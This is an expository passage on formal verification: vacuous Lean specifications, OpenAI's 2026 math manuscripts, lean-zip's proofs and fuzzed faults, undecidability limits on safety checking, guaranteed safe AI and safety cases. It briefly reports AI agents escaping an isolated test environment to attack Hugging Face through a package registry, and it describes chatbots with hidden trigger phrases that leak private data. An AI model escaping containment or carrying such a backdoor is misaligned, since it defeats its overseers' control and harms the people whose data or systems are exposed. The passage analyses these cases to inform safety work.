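Here `timer` and `dose` give the timer's reading and the dose at each second t, both as natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. The second line is a hypothesis, that the reading falls every second. The last line is the conclusion. Nothing in the statement limits the dose, yet Lean would accept a proof of it:

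1. Suppose the timer starts at 5. By the hypothesis it reads at most 4 after one second, and at most 0 after five.
2. After six seconds it would have to read less than 0, which no natural number does.
3. The same happens from any starting number, so no timer satisfies the hypothesis.
4. A contradiction implies every statement, including the one about the dose.

Such a theorem is vacuously true, because no pump satisfies its hypothesis. The engineer should have required the reading to fall only while it is above 0. The proof would then have failed, and the engineer would have discovered that the statement never connects the timer to the dose.

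Conventions can mislead a reader even when the hypotheses make sense. Lean's division must return a number for every input, so its developers defined x/0 as 0. This causes no contradiction, because theorems such as x/x = 1 require that x is not 0. But it makes "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" a theorem, because x = 0 satisfies it. If a specification requires a server's total waiting time divided by the number of requests answered to be at most two seconds, a server that answers none meets it, much as the empty list met the first sorting specification.

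### The October catalogue

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. Many came with Lean files, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without them could contain errors.

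*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formalization by late November. A catalogue in the repository lists the formal statements, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that the catalogue lists its own review status as "unchecked". Lean had accepted the proofs, but the catalogue did not state that anyone had compared the formal statements with what mathematicians mean by them.

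One entry shows what such a comparison involves. It claims that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, is not 0 at any complex number s whose real part exceeds 7/8. The formal claim fits on one line, but it depends on how Lean's library, Mathlib, defines the zeta function. The ordinary function grows without limit near s = 1 and has no value there. Lean requires a value, and Mathlib's definition gives about −0.98. If it gave 0, as division by zero does in Lean, the formal claim would be false even if the mathematicians' claim were true. A reader who knew only the ordinary function would not think to check this.

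The claim is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed it when OpenAI released it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and experts usually need months or years to review a result this important.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release, whose catalogue lists twelve main results with the name of each Lean statement and the axioms its proof uses. Anyone checking the translation into Lean could read twelve statements, which is much less work than refereeing 249 pages of papers. The catalogue marked the results "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had examined them but peer review had not begun.

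### Errors and objections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

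Formalization would catch a sign error, because the faulty step would not follow from the previous one. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. These failures make no difference to a result with a checked formal proof, since one valid proof is enough, but they matter a great deal for the other results. If the model failed on 3,600 problems but wrote a convincing wrong proof for 1% of them, those 36 false results would make up about a tenth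 of the 372 families. Readers cannot estimate this share without knowing how the model behaves when it fails.

Some specialists could not judge the manuscripts because they could not understand them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also consulted GPT-5.6 Sol, whose response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That response is weak evidence unless it identifies a specific mistake that other people can check, as they could with the sign error. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw did better at citing other authors.

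OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. The group said that its participation did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

### Which Navier–Stokes statement the model proved

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The institute's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would count as a solution. Statements A and B say that a flow with no external force always stays smooth, A for flow in unlimited space and B for flow that repeats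 periodically in space. Statements C and D say that, in the same two settings, there is some smooth starting flow and smooth external force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.

Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI says its model proved C and D. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite, while its total energy stays finite. C is not the exact opposite of A, because C allows an external force. The institute's rules accept a proof of C, but that proof does not by itself show whether a fluid with no external force can break down.

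The word "smooth" in the description of the force is essential. The equations can be written with the force f on one side:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, or resistance to flow. If u and p are smooth, every term on the right is smooth, so f must be too. If a formalization of C left out the requirement that the force be smooth, anyone could choose a force that suddenly jumps and prove in a line or two that no smooth solution exists. Lean would accept this proof, though it would have no bearing on the problem the institute set.

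Mathematicians seem to accept OpenAI's proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that, two weeks after the announcement, they believed it was technically correct but had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. The Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved and wanted the proof analysed and verified. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which OpenAI denied, but the dispute is about credit rather than whether the theorem is true.

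De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining and reusing its proof. Here, mathematicians largely believed the proof before they could explain it. They could do so because the problem is famous and its official wording has been public since 2000, so they had a statement to compare with the Lean file. A new result about an obscure question has no official wording, and perhaps only a few specialists could tell whether its formalization is right.

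### What the theorem about lean-zip covers

Software specifications raise the same difficulty, and most programs lack even an informal specification that experts agree on. Compression is one of the easier cases. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces one of the main theorems. For any data d smaller than one gigabyte (1,073,741,824 bytes) and any compression level k, it states that

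decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

In other words, compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. This guarantee covers far more inputs than anyone could test, and it rules out data loss, the worst failure a compression program can have in ordinary use. A person can read and understand the theorem in a minute.

The theorem leaves out several things that people want, however. It would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, but then no file would get smaller. No program can shorten every file and also recover every original. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹), so at least two files would have to share a compressed version, and the program could not recover both. Adding the requirement that the output always be shorter as a hypothesis would make the theorem vacuous, like the one about the pump.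 How well a program compresses depends on which files people actually have, so somebody has to measure it on examples.

The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. On its own, it doesn't show that lean-zip can open files made by other programs or that it handles malicious files well, and it doesn't limit the time or memory the program uses. The project had other proofs about parts of the compression process, but none of them covered these two faults.

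### The faults around lean-zip

The blog's author asked a Claude agent to find faults in a copy of lean-zip. He had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

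It found no memory faults in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes and uses the extra 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum with numbers that start again at 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more than that into memory, overwriting whatever is stored next. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

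The second fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads a ZIP file's list of contents. The parser used the size recorded in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. An ordinary unzip program first checks the recorded size against the file's actual size. The agents that built lean-zip had not proved anything about the parser.

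As with seL4, the known faults were in the parts without proofs. The developers could have avoided the parser fault by specifying that the program must reject impossible sizes and proving that it does. The runtime fault is harder to rule out because the round-trip theorem describes lean-zip as a mathematical function, which never runs out of memory or overwrites anything. The developers would need a separate proof about the C++ runtime to rule out this fault.

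The verified code's clean result over 105 million runs is better evidence for writing such software in a language like Lean than for the added value of the round-trip theorem. Lean prevents most memory faults in any program written in it, with or without theorems, and Claude's own assessment credited Lean's type system. The result doesn't count against the theorem either, because the theorem rules out wrong output, and a fuzzer that checks for crashes would not detect a program that returned the wrong data without crashing.

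### Models that write their own specifications

In lean-zip the requirement was easy to state. Benchmarks from 2025 tested whether models could write specifications for many different small programs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave models 189 programming tasks in Lean and scored the code, the specification and the proof separately. With one attempt per task, the best model in the first published results wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0% and a successful proof for 3.6%. A sound and complete specification accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The benchmark checked this largely by testing specifications on examples. The remaining 49% may include specifications that were too strict as well as ones that were too weak.

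*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding test on 161 problems, keeping a reference specification hidden and requiring a formal proof that the model's specification was equivalent to it. All the methods tested struggled to complete the whole task. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models the specification and required only code and a proof. Models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically.

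The low scores for proofs are out of date. Within about a year, agents had proved theorems about a working compression library, and a model had formalized its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. There is no comparable evidence that models have become as good at writing specifications. A stronger prover also makes a bad specification more dangerous, because it will quickly find a contradiction in the hypotheses that a weak prover would often miss, and return a valid proof of a vacuous theorem.

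### Automatic checks on a formalization

One way to check a formalization is back-translation. A model that has not seen the original requirement translates the formal statement into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the translation with the requirement. This is good at exposing a missing condition, such as the smoothness of a force. It would probably miss the fault in the pump theorem, because a faithful translation would be "if the timer's reading falls every second, the dose never exceeds 10", which sounds like what the engineer wanted. The reader would still have to notice what that sentence implies. Back-translation would probably also miss the error in the server's average waiting time, unless the translator mentioned what Lean does when the number of requests is 0.

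Testing the specification would catch both mistakes. For the pump, a tool can search for a timer that satisfies the hypothesis, or try to prove that none exists. For the server, it can try an idle one and show that the specification accepts it. For lean-zip, it can substitute a program that does nothing and show that the round-trip theorem still holds. But somebody has to decide whether accepting the idle server is a mistake, since a company might reasonably not want an alarm at night when nobody is using the site. Research theorems are also harder to test than programs. Testers can easily find a smooth force, but it is much harder to find a flow that breaks down, because that is the example the Navier–Stokes proof had to supply.

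The third check is to have two people or models formalize the requirement separately and then prove the two versions equivalent. The proof should fail if one of them forgot a condition, but it will still succeed if both misunderstood the requirement in the same way, which models trained on similar text may well do. *CLEVER* avoids part of this problem by comparing every answer with a reference specification, but someone has to make sure the reference is right.

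Equivalence also means little once both statements have proofs. In ordinary logic any two true statements are equivalent, so "2 + 2 = 4" is provably equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Two formalizations of the Navier–Stokes problem, one faithful and one that omits the smoothness of the force, would be provably equivalent once somebody had proved both. Comparing program specifications is informative because the proof must show that both versions accept the same outputs for every input. For theorems that already have proofs, the checker would have to establish the equivalence without using either proof, or a person would have to compare the definitions.

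Most of what people have to read is usually definitions. Many people have used Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and a serious mistake in it would probably have made some familiar theorem impossible to prove. A definition that a model recently wrote for a single manuscript hasn't been tested by such use. Lean's public leaderboard for formal proofs therefore asks for problems that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of new ones. The organisers review each problem carefully before accepting it, and a program then checks every solution, so people have to read the statement only once, however many proofs the models submit.

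## Guaranteed safe AI and the limits of what can be proven

Unlike a theorem about numbers, a claim that an AI system will not hurt anyone needs a description of the world as well as the right definitions, because the same output can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another. In 2024, 17 researchers proposed writing that description in mathematics and proving AI systems safe relative to it. Critics doubt that anyone can describe enough of the world, and preprints from 2026 claim that logic limits what such proofs can achieve. Some of these limits are real, but they apply to methods that must judge every possible program, so people can still prove that a particular program is safe.

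### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system guaranteed safe if three parts together produce a quantitative guarantee of its safety. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

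The ACAS Xu proofs had no world model, so they covered a network's advice but not whether the aircraft would collide. A proof about collisions would also need equations for how the drone turns and limits on what the other aircraft might do. Clark Barrett, who worked on the ACAS Xu proofs, is one of the 17 researchers.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which has no world model, to level 5. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read. At level 3 the model describes causes and probabilities, and experts have audited it. At level 4 somebody has proved that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

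Specifications have a similar scale. Level 1 is a pool of human judges, like the one that assessed MYCIN. Level 3 is a set of handwritten rules for narrow properties, such as those for ACAS Xu. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation.

The proposal therefore still needs human judgement, but to set up the verification rather than to check individual outputs. Experts may have to audit the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide how much risk is tolerable through collective deliberation. The verifier can then check a system that nobody understands, because the guarantee does not depend on how the developers built it.

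### The case for guarantees

Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but often misses it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with early bridge-building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is better evidence for theory in general than for formal proof, because bridge engineers work with estimates and safety margins.

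A safety guarantee can allow for errors in the model of the world, which is one reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. Suppose the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved a 1,000-step plan safe in the model. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or about 99.9%. If the chance of error at each step is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37%.

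Somebody has to estimate that error rate by comparing the model with the world, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, in which past errors would be a poor guide to future ones.

They also argue that an AI system must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but the system's predictions may be buried in weights that nobody can interpret, which would make them useless to the verifier. A safety proof also has to cover everything the system might do, whereas a dangerous system needs only one plan that works.

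The best reply from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. For example, the designers of the Thule radar did not account for the moon. If they had written their model down, an outsider would at least have had a chance to notice the omission.

People are especially hard to model, but instead of predicting exactly what they will do, a verifier can require the system to be safe under a whole set of possible behaviours. For example, a model for a driverless car could let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to three metres per second. Allowing for more behaviours makes the car more cautious, and if pedestrians could move at any speed, the car might be provably safe only while parked.

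Another way to make proof easier is to replace part of a neural network with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a Python program. Researchers then used Dafny to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

It was a toy example, as Tegmark said, and the same approach may not work for many skills. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with over 100 participants, notes that a physicist could program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. The statement, to which Dalrymple and Tegmark contributed, concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems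 behave.

### Objections from the physical world

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses a Mars landing to show that a proof may cover only a small part of a mission. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the software for landing the Perseverance rover would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not guarantee a successful landing or rule out a failure caused by a defective transistor in the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

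Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which had two billion atoms.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly thought that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can substitute for work on AI safety. He argued that developers who built only verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

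One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked a stronger claim than his opponents made. His opponents had also proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This guarantee would not require simulating anyone's body, because the machine could compare each requested sequence with a list of forbidden ones, and a proof could cover that comparison. But biologists would have to write the list, and the machine would still make any dangerous sequence they left out.

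The two sides also use the word "guarantee" differently. Dickson takes the advocates to be promising failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world, but the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows a guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dickson thinks it would be much more reasonable to use formal models to roughly estimate failure rates, but he does not think such estimates should be called guarantees.

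Dickson's objection about identity is harder to answer. As with computer chips, a valid proof about a DNA machine's design does not show that a particular machine matches that design. Users of an online chatbot cannot even inspect the machine it runs on. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive, continuous inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

In a reply to Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an advocate of provably safe AI agreed with most of his specific comments but thought that AI would soon bring both stronger adversaries and much greater mathematical ability. The prediction about mathematical ability has held up well. Dickson had also expected AI to help prove theorems, but he argued that modelling and specification were the greatest difficulties. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are consistent with this view, since they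 concern mathematics and software, for which people had already supplied the objects or the equations.

### What the British programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme initially led by Dalrymple. In an April call for proposals, ARIA (2025) said it planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

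In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled its search for a team to carry out the next phase of the machine-learning work. The programme's leaders thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. They also expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, which made a dedicated team less valuable.

ARIA put more effort into a language and platform where people can maintain world models and specifications and check proofs. The programme had also planned to demonstrate AI systems with quantitative guarantees in physical settings, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the main focus of this part then moved to cybersecurity. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, still describes the original aim as showing that frontier AI can be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees.

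By 2026, the programme had changed course before making its planned demonstration in physical settings. ARIA says that it will develop its tools into open, usable infrastructure, which suggests that they exist but are not yet ready for general use. The change of focus to cybersecurity is sensible because much of what has to be modelled there is software that people can read, so the model is more likely to be accurate. According to its description of the programme, ARIA also funds six teams to study how specifications can reflect the values of society, and that work would still be needed even with a better prover.

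### Why no procedure can sort every program

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier could not judge every program, because no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. Suppose a procedure H could always do this correctly. We could then write a program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H outputs that it stops, and stops if H outputs that it runs forever. Either answer would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

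The same is true of safety. Suppose that programs can open a safe, which they must never do, and that a procedure S always reports correctly whether a program would ever open it. We could use S to solve the halting problem for any program M:

1. Write a new program P that simulates M without letting the simulation touch the safe. If the simulation finishes, P opens the safe.
2. If M stops, the simulation finishes and P opens the safe.
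3. If M runs forever, P never gets past the simulation, so the safe stays shut.
4. P is therefore unsafe exactly when M stops, and S's answer about P tells us whether M stops.
5. No procedure can tell us this for every M, so S cannot exist.

In a November 2026 preprint on safety and provability, Kang and Kim state the argument's assumptions. Some program must be able to commit the violation, and simulating M first must neither cause the violation nor prevent it later. If the computer has no connection to the safe, every program is trivially safe. Engineers can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by removing a dangerous ability.

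In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that could be written in a few lines of code. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved when he wrote, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, so no practical test would make the program open the safe. But nobody could certify that it never will without proving the conjecture.

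Better AI can't remove this limit. An AI system could search for a way to make a program misbehave, stop without finding one after some calculated amount of work, and call the program safe. If it were wrong about only finitely many programs, we could put those programs in a table, check the table first and trust the system about everything else. That would be a perfect procedure, which cannot exist. Kang and Kim conclude that every such system must be wrong about infinitely many programs, however good its guesses are. This does not show that the mistakes are common, or that they involve programs anyone would want to run.

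Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice, even a few hundred bits give far too many states to check, as do the switches in an ACAS Xu network.

Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can avoid most of this work for every program, though a clever one might for most. Suppose a checker has to decide whether a program will open the safe within T steps. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finished well before T steps, it would be wrong about that program. A checker that is always right must therefore take about as long on some programs as running them would.

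### One failure, one proof

A single run can refute a safety claim, because anyone can repeat the run and see the violation. Passing tests, however many, establishes only that the program was safe on those inputs for the number of steps it ran.

The situation is reversed for the claim that a theorem has a proof. One proof that passes a sound checker establishes it, while a million failed attempts don't show that no proof exists. Kang and Kim write the two claims like this:

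- Program P is safe: for every input x and number of steps s, P does not commit a violation on x within s steps.
- Sentence σ is provable: there is some p such that p is a proof of σ.

Logicians call the first a Π₁ statement and the second a Σ₁ statement. A program can check any single x and s for the first, or any single p for the second. The first is true only if the check succeeds for every x and s, while the second needs only one p for which it succeeds.

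Kang and Kim use this to compare two events at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published its catalogue of mathematical manuscripts. In both cases a model proposed many candidates, and a program or computer showed which ones worked. The agents needed only one successful attack, and the model doing mathematics needed only one valid proof for each theorem. The people responsible for the test environment needed every possible attack to fail, which their tests could not establish.

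Failing to find an answer is also more dangerous in safety testing than in mathematics. If testers find no attack, people may start relying on an unsafe system, whereas mathematicians lose only some computing time when a model finds no proof.

Kang and Kim count a claim as assured only if somebody has proved it, so by their definition a long record of success gives no assurance about the next case. This standard is reasonable against attackers, who can search for the one input that nobody tested. It is less useful for traffic, because Waymo's record is good evidence about how often its cars injure people, even though it does not prove that the next journey will be safe.

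The asymmetry also depends on the kind of requirement. Suppose a program must eventually answer every customer. No finite run can prove that the program has failed, because a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow, or that it will succeed, because another customer may never get one. Pérez-Acle shows that there is no general method for confirming either compliance or violations for requirements of this sort. Adding a deadline makes violations easy to confirm, since one customer who waits too long is enough.

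### Proving a particular program safe

Undecidability means that no single procedure gives the right answer about every program's safety. It does not rule out a proof that a particular program is safe, though people sometimes conclude that it does. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes even though there is no general method for proving theorems.

Consider a counter that starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 2, and suppose that something terrible happens if it reaches 7. The counter runs forever, so nobody can test every step. But we can prove that it never reaches 7 by using the invariant "the counter is even":

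1. The counter starts at 0, which is even.
2. Adding 2 to an even number gives another even number.
3. Since 7 is odd, the counter never reaches it.

This covers infinitely many steps because step 2 applies to all of them. The seL4 proof uses far more complicated invariants in the same way.

The hard part is finding a suitable invariant. The claim we want to prove, that the counter is not 7, does not work as one. It is true at the start, but the second step of the argument fails because the counter could be 5, and adding 2 to 5 gives 7. We need the stronger fact that the counter is even, which rules out 5. A person or an AI system may have to try many candidates before finding one that works, and some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory.

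Developers can reduce this difficulty because they choose which programs to write. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system that contains AI agents so that its safety is proven before deployment. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones.

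### Four conditions for a proof to matter

A valid proof about the counter would still be useless if it did not accurately describe the actual counter on somebody's desk. Kang and Kim give four conditions for a safety proof to guarantee anything about a deployed system. The table shows how they apply to the counter.

| Condition | How it could fail | What a further proof could settle |
|---|---|---|
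| The verifier is sound | A bug lets it accept a "proof" that the counter never reaches 4 | Whether the verifier's code accepts only valid proofs, provided that we trust whatever checks the further proof |
| The theory is consistent | Its axioms contradict each other, so it can prove anything | Whether the theory is consistent, but only in a stronger theory that we would also have to trust |
| The definitions are adequate | The dangerous value was 8, but somebody wrote 7 | Whether the definitions have some expected consequence, but not whether they express what people meant |
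| The model fits the deployed system | The real counter goes only from 0 to 8 and then starts again, so after 8 it shows 1, 3, 5 and 7 | Whether the model agrees with a more detailed one, but not whether the detailed one fits the real counter |

Proof is most useful for establishing that the verifier itself is correct, as Davis showed with Milawa, although people still have to trust the simplest checker and the computer that runs it.

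The second condition is weaker than it may seem, because a safety proof needs only a consistent theory. Suppose a theory proved that the counter never reaches 4. The counter reaches 4 after two steps, and the theory could prove this too by calculating 0 + 2 + 2, so it would contradict itself. Proving any false safety claim would lead to a contradiction in this way, since a violation is a finite calculation that the theory can reproduce.

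Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove the first one consistent, but then the stronger theory's consistency needs support too. This is not a good reason to distrust safety proofs in practice. Every proof in a theory relies on that theory being consistent, and mathematicians have had much longer to look for contradictions than anyone has had to test a new program.

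No proof can completely settle the last two conditions, because each compares something formal with something outside the formal system. The Hugging Face attack shows how the fourth can fail. According to Kang and Kim, the environment's testers treated one component, a package registry, as a channel for downloading software. But an attacker could also make the real registry send its own requests. A safety proof based on the testers' model would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

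A program, rather than a person, could make the comparison with the world. It could monitor a deployed system and raise an alarm when the system's behaviour departs from the model, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for world models. But the monitor can compare only what its sensors record, and its results still cover only a finite number of cases.

### Whether the stronger limits reach real systems

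Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides whether they may run. The gatekeeper uses rulebooks, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle shows that no rulebook can certify all safe programs without also certifying an unsafe one.

His proof that every rulebook leaves something out uses a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would be wrong. A reliable rulebook therefore never certifies the program, and the program never opens the safe. This reasoning shows that the program is safe if the rulebook is reliable, so a second rulebook that included this assumption could certify it. The argument therefore does not identify a safe program that nobody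 could ever certify.

The theorem also assumes that programs can perform any computation for any length of time. This may fit an agent that writes and runs its own code, but it does not fit a single pass through a neural network, which always finishes. The gatekeeper's only failure is that it cannot approve every safe program, so rejecting everything it cannot certify makes it less useful but not dangerous. Pérez-Acle accepts this and shows that a gatekeeper can work if some checkable set of programs includes all those it must admit and none that are forbidden.

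He also examined 2.2 million short random programs and found that only 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length. The obstacle therefore comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. These results offer little reassurance if a capable agent is writing the programs, because random code is a poor guide to what such an agent might do.

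Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit based on how much information a case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan considers strings that record an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow. His theorem is that a reliable theory cannot prove "this case complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n" once n is large enough:

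1. Suppose that the theory could prove such a statement for some very large n.
2. A program could go through all the theory's proofs until it found one, and then print the case that the statement describes.
3. This program would be short, because it needs only the theory's rules and the number n.
4. The case would then have low complexity, which contradicts the statement.

The argument is sound, but it does not support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. The theorem shows that the verifier cannot prove both halves of the statement together, and the difficulty may lie entirely in the half about complexity. Suppose the policy is that a car must never exceed 30 miles per hour, and a case contains a million recorded speeds. The record may be extremely complex, but a simple program can prove that the car complied by comparing each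 speed with 30.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. If his conclusion held for every policy, this could not work with a fixed checker either, because the complex cases would have no valid proofs for it to accept. His theorem limits what we can prove about complexity, and it does not rule out checking whether a particular output obeys a clear rule.

Another proposed limit, which Pérez-Acle distinguishes from his own, is that tests can miss differences in how systems behave. Two chatbots might give identical answers to every test question even though one has been trained to reveal private data when a user types a phrase that the evaluators never tried. The argument assumes that the evaluators see only the answers. If they could also read the program, they might find the phrase immediately.

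Dalrymple and colleagues cite research suggesting that somebody can hide such a trigger in a neural network so well that finding it is as hard as breaking a code, even with access to the weights. The limit on testing therefore applies to deployed language models more directly than undecidability does, because it doesn't depend on unlimited memory or running time, and developers still rely mainly on tests to decide whether these models are safe to release.

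## Certifying frontier AI models

Developers release frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, without a proof that they are safe, and new versions appear too quickly for any of them to build a long safety record. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic instead supported their releases with tests and written arguments. Each company mostly judged its own arguments, but Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

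### Building a safety case

Developers have begun to organise this evidence into safety cases, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses before it deploys new software. Anthropic follows the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given application in a given environment. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but it would ideally like a safety case to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

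Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments to show that a system is "acceptably safe". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Neither phrase sets a numerical limit on risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable before anyone can judge whether the argument succeeds.

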